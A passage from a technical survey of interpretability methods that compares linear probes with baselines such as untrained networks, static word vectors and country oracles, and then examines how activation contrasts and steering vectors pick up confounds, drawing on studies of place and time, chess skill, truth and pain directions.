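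Elsewhere, probes score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies linear probes to a transformer trained to build drug-like molecules. On 32,054 molecules, the probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and the untrained copy came within 0.036 for every other property. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had clearly changed it. The probes were insensitive to that change because the atom descriptions in the input already made the properties easy to decode.

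Language models with random weights can also yield scores above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports the same search for readable features in three trained language models and in copies with random weights. Scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for the random ones, where chance is 0.5. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between the input vectors, which random layers preserve.

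Some "untrained" baselines are only partly untrained. Hewitt and Liang, and later Voita and Titov, kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still reached 96.3% on parts of speech, close to the 96.6% it reached on the second layer of trained ELMo. Description length separated trained and random layers better than accuracy did. For parts of speech in the first layer, Voita and Titov found an accuracy of 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, but online code lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits. Their online and variational codes did not always agree. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) in the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8, while the online code was shorter for the trained one.

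An untrained baseline can show that training made a property easier to decode, but not what the network learned. A model trained on text learns which words tend to occur together, and this could give Lyon and Marseille similar activations even if the model has no internal map of France.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

The best-known probes for place and time come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). The datasets included 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, along with American places, New York City locations, artworks and news headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each entry through the Llama-2 language models (7 to 70 billion parameters) and recorded the activation at its last token. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude, or a date such as the year of death.

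On held-out names, R² for places around the world was 0.881 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.911 with the largest. For year of death, the values were 0.785 and 0.835. For places within New York City, they were only 0.219 and 0.359. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and adding a hidden layer to the probe made little difference. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly and have "basic ingredients of a world model". The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *muddles about models*, had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models".

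Gurnee and Tegmark raised a more specific doubt themselves. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and nothing finer. A linear probe could then compute

predicted latitude = Σ_c (average latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0)

Paris lies at 48.9° N and Marseille at 43.3° N, but this probe would put both at about 47° N. Its predictions for the whole world would still look like a good map. The model would represent only which country each city is in, and the probe's weights would encode the countries' locations, learned from the coordinates in its training data.

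Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place in that country, they measured how often the predictions for other places landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a spatial representation, since directions for larger regions could produce the same pattern.

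Control tasks do little to resolve this doubt, which is about what the model learned about the names from text. They measure how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. Memorisation helps when a word such as "dog" appears in both the training and the test sentences, because its label carries over. In these datasets the test names are new, so a probe that had memorised random coordinates for the training names would do no better than chance on the test names.

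### Rough maps in word statistics

A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, learned from the words that appear near it. "Washington" has the same vector whether the text is about the city, the state or the president. Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText are common methods for learning them.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed Word2Vec and several language models for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. They compared each probe's average error with that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With linear probes, training on the real coordinates cut the error by 50% for Word2Vec, 45% for the smaller BERT, 56% for the larger BERT and 36% for GPT-2. When the probes had a hidden layer, Word2Vec did best. The predictions were crude, with average errors of roughly 2,500 to 5,000 km, and the language models had no general advantage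 over Word2Vec.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word counts can produce something like a map. Suppose that how often two place names or years occur together depends only on the distance between them:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the two words, P(i, j) is how often they appear near each other, and C is a function of distance. Methods such as Word2Vec learn vectors whose main components capture the largest patterns in these counts. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced positions on a loop, these components are sine and cosine waves of the position. When words for nearby positions co-occur most, the waves with the longest wavelengths are usually the largest.

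A weighted sum of waves can recover the position itself. For x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

If positions are spread evenly around a loop, a linear probe that finds the right weights reaches an R² of 0.61 with the first wave alone, 0.76 with two waves and 0.83 with three. Real places and years don't lie on a loop, but Karkada and colleagues derived similar waves for a line and found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

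The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months appearing together. The months' co-occurrence with other words was enough to place them. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords.

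The theory covers fixed word vectors but not what a language model does with context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer, and Karkada and colleagues don't explain why. The theory does give a reason to expect a decodable map in anything that has learned which words occur together, including a table of word vectors that computes nothing. This doesn't make the maps in language models any less real.

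### The same probes on fixed vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran Gurnee and Tegmark's test on static word vectors, using the same place names, historical figures and train-test split. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors for names with several words. R² was between 0.42 and 0.59, depending on the method and the target. In the same analysis, Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.88 on coordinates and 0.78 on year of death, close to the published values.

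Averaged word vectors have an obvious handicap, because they can't settle which Paris or which Washington a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which learns static vectors for the subjects of Wikipedia articles as well as for words. The entity vector for a city reflects the associations of that city only. This comparison uses the places and people that have such a vector:

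| Representation | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B (a smaller language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
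| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

By R², entity vectors match Pythia on places and Llama-2 on dates. But Pythia's median error on places is 1,192 km, about half that of the entity vectors. R² squares the errors, so a few very large misses can offset many accurate predictions, and Pythia must make more of those misses.

The words closest to the place names suggest what a probe on static vectors can use. GloVe vectors for places further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for places further west are closer to the American universities "ucla" and "purdue". The words nearest to southern places include "mozambican" and "dengue". Some single words correlate with a coordinate at up to 0.45, although none specifies a location.

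Barenholtz applied the same baseline to emotions. Another team had reported emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories by a language model that was not allowed to name the emotion or use a synonym. A story about despair may still mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who left. On similar stories from a replication, averaged word vectors distinguished each of 12 emotions from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Their accuracy in choosing among all 12 was 41% to 51%, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. Static vectors also reproduced much of the decoding evidence for a "pain direction" in language models.

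### Countries and centuries

The scores for places mostly measure how well a representation sorts them by country. Barenholtz built an "oracle" that was given each place's true country and predicted the average coordinates of that country's training places. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's scores. For historical figures, an oracle given only the century had an R² that rounds to 1.00, because the data span almost 2,800 years.

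An R² of 0.88 is therefore compatible with a representation that has no geography finer than countries and even gets some countries wrong. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country. This removed all differences within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

A map should also order places within a country. Barenholtz measured this with the correlation r between predicted and true positions after subtracting country averages. For latitude and longitude, r was 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2, and 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. No representation meaningfully ordered historical figures within a century, with r at most 0.12 on the full test set.

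But these correlations understate what Llama-2's activations contain. Only about 4% of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so getting those differences right barely reduces the squared error that the probe minimises. Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest. R² dropped to 0.01 or less because nearly all the variation is between countries. Yet the new probe ordered places within countries better than the original, with r = 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

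Part of that finer ordering comes from information shared with static vectors. When Barenholtz removed the part of the remaining activations that GloVe-type vectors could predict, r fell to 0.46 and 0.39, whereas removing random directions with the same share of the variance left it at 0.54 and 0.52. Much of the ordering remained even without country membership and linearly predictable word associations. This is some of the best evidence in the study that Llama-2 encodes more about places than which country they are in, though richer word associations could still explain it.

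### Held-out continents and periods

A random split can put Paris in the training data and Marseille in the test data, so a probe can succeed by learning where France is. Barenholtz made the test harder by training probes on four continents and testing them on the fifth, for each continent in turn. Every representation did worse than predicting the average position of the test places. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for entity vectors. With the Americas held out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152.5 degrees, compared with 8 degrees over all places under a random split.

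For dates, however, the language models' representations contained a small amount of information that carried over to an unseen period. When Barenholtz held out blocks of years, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for GloVe, Word2Vec and the entity vectors.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did better on held-out countries than on held-out continents because the countries' neighbours stayed in the training data. If French place names share associations with Belgian and Spanish ones, a probe can place France roughly without training on any French location. Leaving out a continent removes most of those neighbours. It also tests more than whether the model has a map, since most longitudes in the Americas lie outside the range covered by the other four continents and the probe has to extrapolate to them. The failure on held-out continents is strong evidence against a single direction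 that encodes longitude worldwide. A model could still encode positions another way, such as points on a sphere, and a linear probe for longitude might not extend correctly to an unseen part of the sphere.

### What the static baseline cannot settle

Barenholtz argues that decoding accuracy and success on new names don't establish that language models have world models, but does not claim that they lack them. Llama-2's R² is 0.28 to 0.41 higher than GloVe's, and the 95% intervals for the differences exclude zero. Averaging Llama-2's input vectors over all the tokens of a name gives an R² of only 0.53 and 0.60 on coordinates, so most of its advantage over GloVe comes from what the later layers compute.

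The entity vectors also have two advantages over Llama-2. Each vector already belongs to a specific entity, while the string "Washington" given to Llama-2 must be resolved to a particular Washington. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz therefore treats the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations can support most of the decoding once the right referent is given. They don't show that Llama-2 produces its answers the same way. The largest model in the comparison has 7 billion parameters, while Gurnee and Tegmark's strongest results come from a model with 70 billion.

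Gurnee and Tegmark held one neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values and found that this could change the decade the model predicted for a song, a film or a book. Comparing decoding scores cannot account for the effects of such interventions. The same test cannot be run on a static vector, because there is no later computation to change.

The static baseline is a suitable test under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, which excludes states that an equally simple function could extract directly from the input. For text, a linear probe on static vectors can reasonably serve as that function. An equivalent baseline for Othello would give every move a fixed vector and average the vectors over the game. That average can record which squares are occupied, but it discards the order of the moves, which can determine whose disc is on a square. Near-perfect probes for "mine" and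 "yours" are therefore harder to explain without a world model than probes for the location of a city.

### Tracing what a probe reads

Baselines work by comparing scores. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, instead traced a probe's score back through the network to find what produced it. They replaced the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers. If a latent has the value z and adds the direction d to the residual stream, its direct contribution to the score of a probe with direction θ is

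z(θ·d)

Latents can also contribute indirectly, by making other latents more or less active. The procedure, which Palit and colleagues call concept-targeted attribution, traces both direct and indirect contributions and produces a graph of the latents that contribute to the score for one prompt.

Palit and colleagues applied the method to a sentiment probe trained on film reviews labelled positive or negative. The most informative latent appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts. They interpret it as detecting the kind of text rather than the opinion in it. Such a latent could, for example, add 3 points to the probe's score for every film review, which would explain much of the score's size but wouldn't help distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

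Other latents came closer to matching sentiment. One was active on positive superlatives, but also on the same words in factual names. Another was active on expressions of surprise, regret and suspicion, more often in negative reviews but not only there. Palit and colleagues suspect that the opinion in a review often depends on the whole sentence, including negation and metaphor, and that a list of individual latents therefore recovers only part of what the probe reads.

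Probes for other concepts also relied on peculiarities of their datasets:

- **Reasoning:** One latent appeared in the graphs for 71 prompts that required several steps of reasoning and in none of those for simple recall. It was active on comparisons between two options, such as "formal or casual".
- **Truthfulness:** An important latent was active on the names of cities and countries. Many false statements in the dataset put a city in the wrong country.

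Both latents could help a probe score well on its own test set but mislead it on text written differently. The main advantage of tracing over comparing scores is that it can reveal a confound nobody had thought to include in a baseline. Its results depend on the quality of the transcoder, which may merge several properties into one latent or miss some. The interpretations also rest on the examples that activate each latent most strongly. In another test, removing latents that contributed only to the toxicity score lowered that score without changing the next word, so decodable information may not affect a given output.

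### Which baseline answers which doubt

A researcher with a high probe score should choose a comparison that tests whichever alternative explanation seems most plausible. For example, memorisation is a serious concern when a large probe is tested on words that also appear in its training data, but a minor one when a linear probe is tested on new city names.

| Doubt | Comparison | Still possible after a good result |
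|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised the labels | Random labels and selectivity | The network encodes a confound and the probe reads it |
| The score depends on a large probe or a lot of training data | Description length | The regularity belongs to a confound |
| The input and the architecture are enough | The same network with random weights | Training added word associations but no world model |
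| Word associations are enough | Static word or entity vectors for the same items | The model has richer associations of the same kind |
| The probe reads only country or century | A group oracle, scores within groups, and held-out groups | The probe reads finer groups, such as regions within countries |
| The probe reads the topic or style of the text | Tracing the latents behind its score | The transcoder hides or merges the relevant properties |

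## Contrasting activations with and without a property

An activation contrast finds a direction for a property by averaging the activations with the property and subtracting the average of those without it. It uses the same labelled activations as a linear probe, but does not fit weights to the labels. Researchers use the direction much as they use a probe's weights. They project activations onto it to detect the property, or add it to the activations during a run to make the model behave as if the property held, which is known as steering.

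Contrasting activations has worked well for broad properties such as a chess player's skill. It is less reliable for isolating a single feature, because the difference between the two groups' average activations includes everything that differs between the groups.

### The difference of means

To find the feature for a connection between two neighbouring maze cells, a researcher would:

1. Collect mazes that have the connection and mazes that lack it.
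2. Run the model on every maze and record the activation at the same layer and the same token, such as the last token of the maze's description.
3. Average the activations within each group.
4. Subtract the average without the connection from the average with it.

Writing c = 1 for mazes with the connection, c = 0 for the others and E for an average, the contrast is

v = E[x | c = 1] − E[x | c = 0]

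To see what v contains, suppose that an activation is a constant vector b plus a sum of features, where feature j has strength fⱼ and a fixed direction dⱼ:

x = b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

Only the strengths vary between inputs, so the average within a group is

E[x | c] = b + Σⱼ E[fⱼ | c] dⱼ

Subtracting one group from the other removes b and leaves

v = Σⱼ (E[fⱼ | c = 1] − E[fⱼ | c = 0]) dⱼ

Each feature contributes to v in proportion to how much its average strength differs between the groups. A feature that encodes the connection therefore contributes in the same way as one that merely tends to be active when the connection exists.

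### A worked example

Suppose the model has three features with perpendicular directions of length 1. One encodes the connection, one encodes whether the solution passes through a nearby cell, and one is a background feature that is active in every maze.

| Feature | Average with the connection | Average without it | Contribution to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection: strength 2 if the connection exists, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
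| Path: strength 5, active in 60% of mazes with the connection and 20% without | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Background: strength 6 in every maze | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The contrast is an equal mixture of the connection and path directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. More mazes wouldn't help, because the averages would converge to the same mixture. Steering with v would insert the connection but also strengthen the path feature by 2.

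The background feature cancels out of v, so a researcher who looked only at v would miss it, even if the model's computation depends on it. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes ReLU(connection + background − 7). It outputs 1 when the connection exists and 0 when it doesn't, but without the background feature it would always output 0.

Researchers sometimes also rank SAE latents by the difference in their mean activation with and without the property. Spies and colleagues compared latents in mazes with and without a given connection. The contrast worked for some connections but not others, partly because path features also changed.

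### Consequences of the change

Some confounds are unavoidable because the property can't change without something else changing too. If a maze has exactly one route between any two cells, removing a connection cuts the maze in two, so the researcher has to add another connection to keep every cell reachable. Likewise, two Othello games that differ in the colour of the disc on D4 must also differ in their moves.

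Changing even a single word in a prompt can change several properties at once. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) subtracted activations for "The cold dog was" from those for "The hot dog was" in Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, intending to contrast food with an animal. To find out what the difference contained, Tuomi built separate directions for edibility, being a pet, and temperature from lists of other nouns. At layer 20, the difference had components of +21 for edibility, −20 for being a pet, and +15 for temperature.

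Tuomi then moved the "cold dog" activation towards "hot dog" along one direction at a time, and measured how much of the probability on food and animal continuations went to food. The share was 0.03 with the edibility direction alone and 0.01 with the pet direction alone, but moving along both gave 0.98. Temperature had no effect, so a large part of the contrast was irrelevant to this prediction. The result comes from one pair of prompts in one model, and the noun-based directions overlap somewhat.

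Contrasts between right and wrong answers have a similar problem, because the activations may differ according to which answer the model gave. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that rarely or never recognised contradictions. When the statements contradicted each other, the correct output was the label "contradiction", and the wrong output was usually "entailment" (that one statement follows from another). They subtracted the average activations for failures from those for successes and steered with the difference.

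Steering only on contradiction items raised accuracy to 100%, but the vector had mostly captured a preference for one label rather than a repair to the model's reasoning. Applying the same vector to rules that a small Llama model had already mastered lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called valid inferences contradictions. Replacing the difference of means with another standard way of extracting a direction lowered accuracy to a similar level, 44.2%, so the problem was in the comparison, not the averaging.

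### Strong features and mismatched tokens

A feature's contribution also depends on its strength. If the path feature in the maze example had strength 50 instead of 5, it would contribute 20 and the connection would still contribute 2. The cosine similarity between v and the connection direction would then be only 0.10.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) introduced a confound to measure its effect. They built contrasts for ten concepts from two datasets of the same size. One had a natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Each contrast was the concept's average activation minus the mean of all the concepts' averages. With the skewed data, the contrast had a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic's direction, and its steering score (on a scale from 0 to 2) was 0.306, compared with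 0.565 for the natural mix.

Differences between tokens can be even larger. The first token of a prompt often has a much longer activation vector than the others, about 20 times as long at layer 8 of Phi-2. Tuomi found that starting just one prompt with "the" instead of "The" changed the direction of the hot dog contrast, even though both activations came from the last word. The contrast's cosine similarity to a cleaner version of itself fell from 0.85 to 0.64.

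The contrast also depends on the token at which the researcher reads the activation. Tuomi compared a sentence about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture. When both ended in "dull", the difference between their activations reflected novels and lectures from the early layers onwards. When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the difference at layer 1 was roughly ten times as long, and word endings such as "ly" and "ers" obscured the topic until the last few layers.

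### When the control set changes the answer

There is often no natural choice of inputs without the property. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 sentences, half describing physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half were controls: fear, negative emotion, bad events in the world, painless bodily sensations and neutral statements.

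Tagliabue and colleagues computed the pain direction by subtracting the average activation over all five control categories from the average over the pain sentences. They then removed the directions that explained half of the variation among the controls. On held-out sentences, the resulting direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. Its average cosine similarity was only 0.12 with a fear direction and 0.21 with a negative-emotion direction, which suggests that the models represent pain separately from other unpleasant states.

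But these values depend heavily on the baseline. The pain direction was a contrast with all the controls, including the fear sentences, whereas the fear direction was a contrast with the neutral sentences only. Tagliabue and colleagues rebuilt all the directions with a common baseline for 23 of the models:

| Baseline | Pain and fear | Pain and negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Original: all controls for pain, neutral sentences for the others | 0.12 | 0.21 |
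| Neutral sentences for every direction | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| All controls for every direction | 0.08 | 0.14 |

A simple model shows why. Suppose that every category except the neutral one has its own feature with strength 1, and that pain, fear, negative emotion and bad events also share an "unpleasantness" feature with strength 1. All the features are perpendicular. Against neutral sentences, the directions are

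pain: unpleasantness + pain feature

fear: unpleasantness + fear feature

Each has length √2 and they share one term, so their cosine similarity is 1/2. Now use all the controls as the baseline for pain. Three of the five control categories are unpleasant, so their average contains 0.6 of the unpleasantness feature and 0.2 of the fear feature. Subtracting it leaves the pain direction with 0.4 of unpleasantness and −0.2 of fear. Its length is √1.32 after counting the other features, so the cosine similarity to the same fear direction is

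(0.4 − 0.2)/(√1.32 × √2) = 0.12

The model matches the published value exactly only by luck, since its strengths are invented and it leaves out the removal step. But subtraction alone can make two directions with a large shared part look almost unrelated. Neither value is wrong. With the neutral baseline, the cosine measures how much pain and fear sentences have in common. Subtracting the pooled controls removes much of what they share, so the cosine then compares mostly what is specific to each.

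Tagliabue and colleagues accept that the low values come partly from the construction. They conclude that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion but also has a distinct part. Barenholtz found the same dependence on the baseline in averaged static word vectors, so both parts can arise without a model that processes sentences.

Additional controls can test for a specific confound. Many pain sentences describe an injury, so Tagliabue and colleagues measured the direction on sentences about injuries that don't hurt. On a standardised scale, pain sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 and painless injuries scored about −0.4 to 0.3. But in every model the painless injuries scored above the other controls, so the direction also responds to injury to some extent.

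### Chess skill

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports one of the clearest successes of contrasting activations. Karvonen trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in records of 16 million human chess games. The records contained no player ratings, but estimating the players' skill helps predict their moves. A linear probe on the larger model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

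For the contrast, Karvonen averaged activations between turns 25 and 35 in 2,000 high-skill games and 2,000 low-skill games, and subtracted the low-skill average. The models then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. Some games began from the standard position and others after 20 random moves. These are the win rates, with draws counting as half a win:

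| Model and start | No steering | Adding the skill vector | Subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The gain from adding the vector was largest in games that opened with random moves, where the larger model's win rate rose 2.6-fold. A model trained to predict human games should play badly if the game so far looks like one between weak players. Karvonen used the skill probe to check whether random openings had this effect, and it classified 99.4% of those games as low-skill. The vector seems to restore ability that the model already had. Karvonen kept the steering weak enough that over 98% of moves remained legal, so the losses after subtracting the vector don't just reflect a broken model.

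Karvonen writes that contrasts worked better than probe directions in all the skill tests, but the published win rates support this only for raising skill. On random boards, the best probe direction raised the larger model's win rate to 42.2% and the smaller one's to 24.7%, both below the contrast's results. For lowering skill from the standard position, the probe directions reduced win rates more than the contrast did, to 7.9% and 3.8%.

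Skill suits a contrast because it affects the whole game. The positions of individual pieces vary widely across 2,000 games per group, so they should largely average out. Other differences between strong and weak players, such as their openings or how many pieces they have lost by turn 25, would not average out. The vector may therefore contain these too, and the win rates can't separate them from skill. This would be a problem for isolating the exact feature that encodes skill, but it matters little if the goal is stronger play.

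### Matched pairs

The usual remedy is to make the two groups as similar as possible in other respects. In a matched pair, the inputs differ only in the property, so everything else cancels when the researcher subtracts one activation from the other. Tuomi's results suggest starting both inputs with the same few words and reading both activations at the same token. To study information that the model stores for later use, it also helps if the model predicts the same next token for both inputs.

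Matched pairs don't remove the effects of other features that change as a consequence of the property. Suppose a researcher adds the connection to mazes without changing anything else, and the path feature switches on in 40% of them. The difference is 2 × connection + 5 × path in those pairs and 2 × connection in the rest, so the average is the same as before. But matching lets the researcher see the problem, because the individual differences point in two directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.37. Keeping only the pairs in which the solution did not change would isolate the connection direction.

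Low agreement between pairs is also a useful warning sign in language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found that, in 36 datasets about a chatbot's behaviour and personality, steering was more reliable when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. High agreement does not rule out a confound, because a difference in topic or wording that occurs in every pair also produces it. Braun also found that seven prompt formats gave distinct directions for the same behaviour, and that these directions steered about equally well. It is therefore hard to treat any one of them as the direction that encodes the behaviour.

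Another approach is to balance the confound across pairs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues steered chatbots with vectors built from pairs that had the same multiple-choice question but different answers. They randomised whether the desired answer was A or B, and Yes or No where that applied, so that the vector would not simply encode a token. The effect of steering still often depended strongly on which letter or word went with the desired answer. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Balanced data can remove a token's average contribution to the vector, but it doesn't guarantee that the vector affects every input in the same way.

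A researcher can also add examples that reverse the confound's correlation with the property. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true from false statements in Llama-2. Among statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the true ones pair closely associated names. Adding "not" makes the Paris statement false but leaves the association just as close. If the association feature contributes +3 to the contrast for ordinary statements and −3 for negated ones, it cancels when the researcher pools equal numbers of both.

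Marks and Tegmark tested the resulting directions by using them to steer the 13-billion-parameter model's judgements of Spanish translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model judged false statements true as confidently as it judged true ones. Adding the negated city statements raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "x is smaller than y" to statements of the form "x is larger than y" lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, even though probes trained on the combined data were more accurate on the same translations. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this drop.

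They also built a contrast between likely and unlikely continuations of text that made no factual claims. Steering with it had an effect of 0.70, almost as large as the city contrast's, even though it detected truth poorly on many datasets. A strong steering effect therefore doesn't establish that a contrast has isolated the property it is named after.

### Averaging several contrasts

Averaging contrasts with different baselines reduces confounds that are specific to one of them. If contrast k contains the shared direction s and an incidental part nₖ, the average over K contrasts is

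(1/K) Σₖ vₖ = s + (1/K) Σₖ nₖ

If the incidental parts are perpendicular and equally long, their average is shorter by a factor of √K, so four contrasts halve it.

Tuomi applied this to "hot dog", using "cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog" as baselines. To see what a contrast contained, Tuomi multiplied it by the model's final linear map and checked which tokens scored highest. With a single baseline, the best food word at the position of "dog" ranked 17 in the language model Pythia-1.4B and 60 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Averaging five contrasts improved the ranks to 3 and 20. A linear probe found the difference between food and animals at that position in both models, so the information was present despite the low ranks.

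Any difference that all the contrasts share will remain in their average. Every baseline in this example is a living dog, so the average still mixes being edible with not being an animal. Choosing good baselines requires some idea of which confounds to vary.

Other methods use several labelled properties together. Xenos and colleagues keep only the part of a contrast that lies in directions where the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. With the skewed topics, this reduced the contrast's cosine similarity to the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071, and steering kept 88% of its score on balanced data. The method needs no topic labels, but it can suppress a confound only if the confound also appears in the other concepts' examples.

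*ConceptBasis* (2026) addresses the problem in images, where a contrast for "airplane" also captures sky. It estimates directions for all labelled concepts in one regression, so each direction describes the effect of one concept with the others held fixed. In the maze example, a regression with labels for both the connection and the path would recover exactly 2 × connection and 5 × path. The method requires a label for every important confound, and examples in which the confound and the property occur separately.

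### Correcting for other variation

Even when a contrast finds a feature's correct direction, measuring activations along it can detect the feature poorly. Suppose truth has the direction (1, 0) and contributes 2 to true statements, and an unrelated feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) varies equally in both groups. The unrelated feature cancels in the contrast, leaving (2, 0), which lies along the truth direction. But measuring a single activation along (1, 0) also includes 0.6 times the unrelated feature's value, so some false statements can score higher than true ones.

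Marks and Tegmark correct for this with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how activations vary around their group's average. They call both versions mass-mean probes:

plain: P(true | x) = σ(v·x)

corrected: P(true | x) = σ((Σ⁻¹v)·x)

σ converts a score into a probability, and the activations are first centred on their mean. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions along which activations vary a lot within the groups. If the unrelated feature causes almost all of that variation, the corrected direction is close to (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the unrelated feature because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The detector therefore almost entirely ignores that feature.

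The corrected direction is a better detector here, but it is no longer the direction in which the model encodes truth, so steering along it would add something else along with truth. Marks and Tegmark used the correction only to classify data like the training data, and the plain contrast for other datasets. They also proved that logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, finds the corrected direction when both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance and the data are unlimited.

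This may be why contrasts often steer better than probes with similar accuracy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the plain contrast from the city statements had an effect of 0.77 in making false statements look true, compared with 0.13 for logistic regression. Across training sets, the contrast beat logistic regression in most comparisons on the smaller model, but the differences were often small in the 70-billion-parameter model.

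The correction can also reduce a confound that differs between the groups. In the maze example, the path feature varies a lot among mazes with the same connection, while the connection feature doesn't vary at all, so the corrected direction depends almost entirely on the connection. But Σ doesn't identify the feature of interest, so if a confound varied less within the groups than that feature did, the correction would give the confound more weight.

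In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) analyse a closely related correction that rescales activations to have the same variance in every direction before fitting a probe. In their synthetic test, a confound agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. When the real feature and the confound both have little noise (a variance of 0.01), their formula gives the real feature a weight of 0.97 and the confound a weight of 0.02, with both features on the same scale. When the noise variance is 1, the weights are 0.40 and 0.24, so much of the confound's influence remains.

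The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. For 512-dimensional activations it has 131,328 separate entries, and with too few examples some directions will by chance seem to have almost no variation. Dividing by these tiny variances magnifies noise, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances before using them.

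## Testing one sparse autoencoder latent at a time

Unlike a probe or a contrast, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions without labels. Researchers need labels only to check whether one of its latents detects a given property. This check is easy to run, but it can pick out a latent that encodes something else or miss information spread across several latents.

### From a latent to a detector

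A latent's value is a number, so using it as a yes-or-no detector requires a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction t of the latent's highest value in the data:

φᵢ,ₜ(x) = 1 if fᵢ(x) > t × (highest value of fᵢ), otherwise 0

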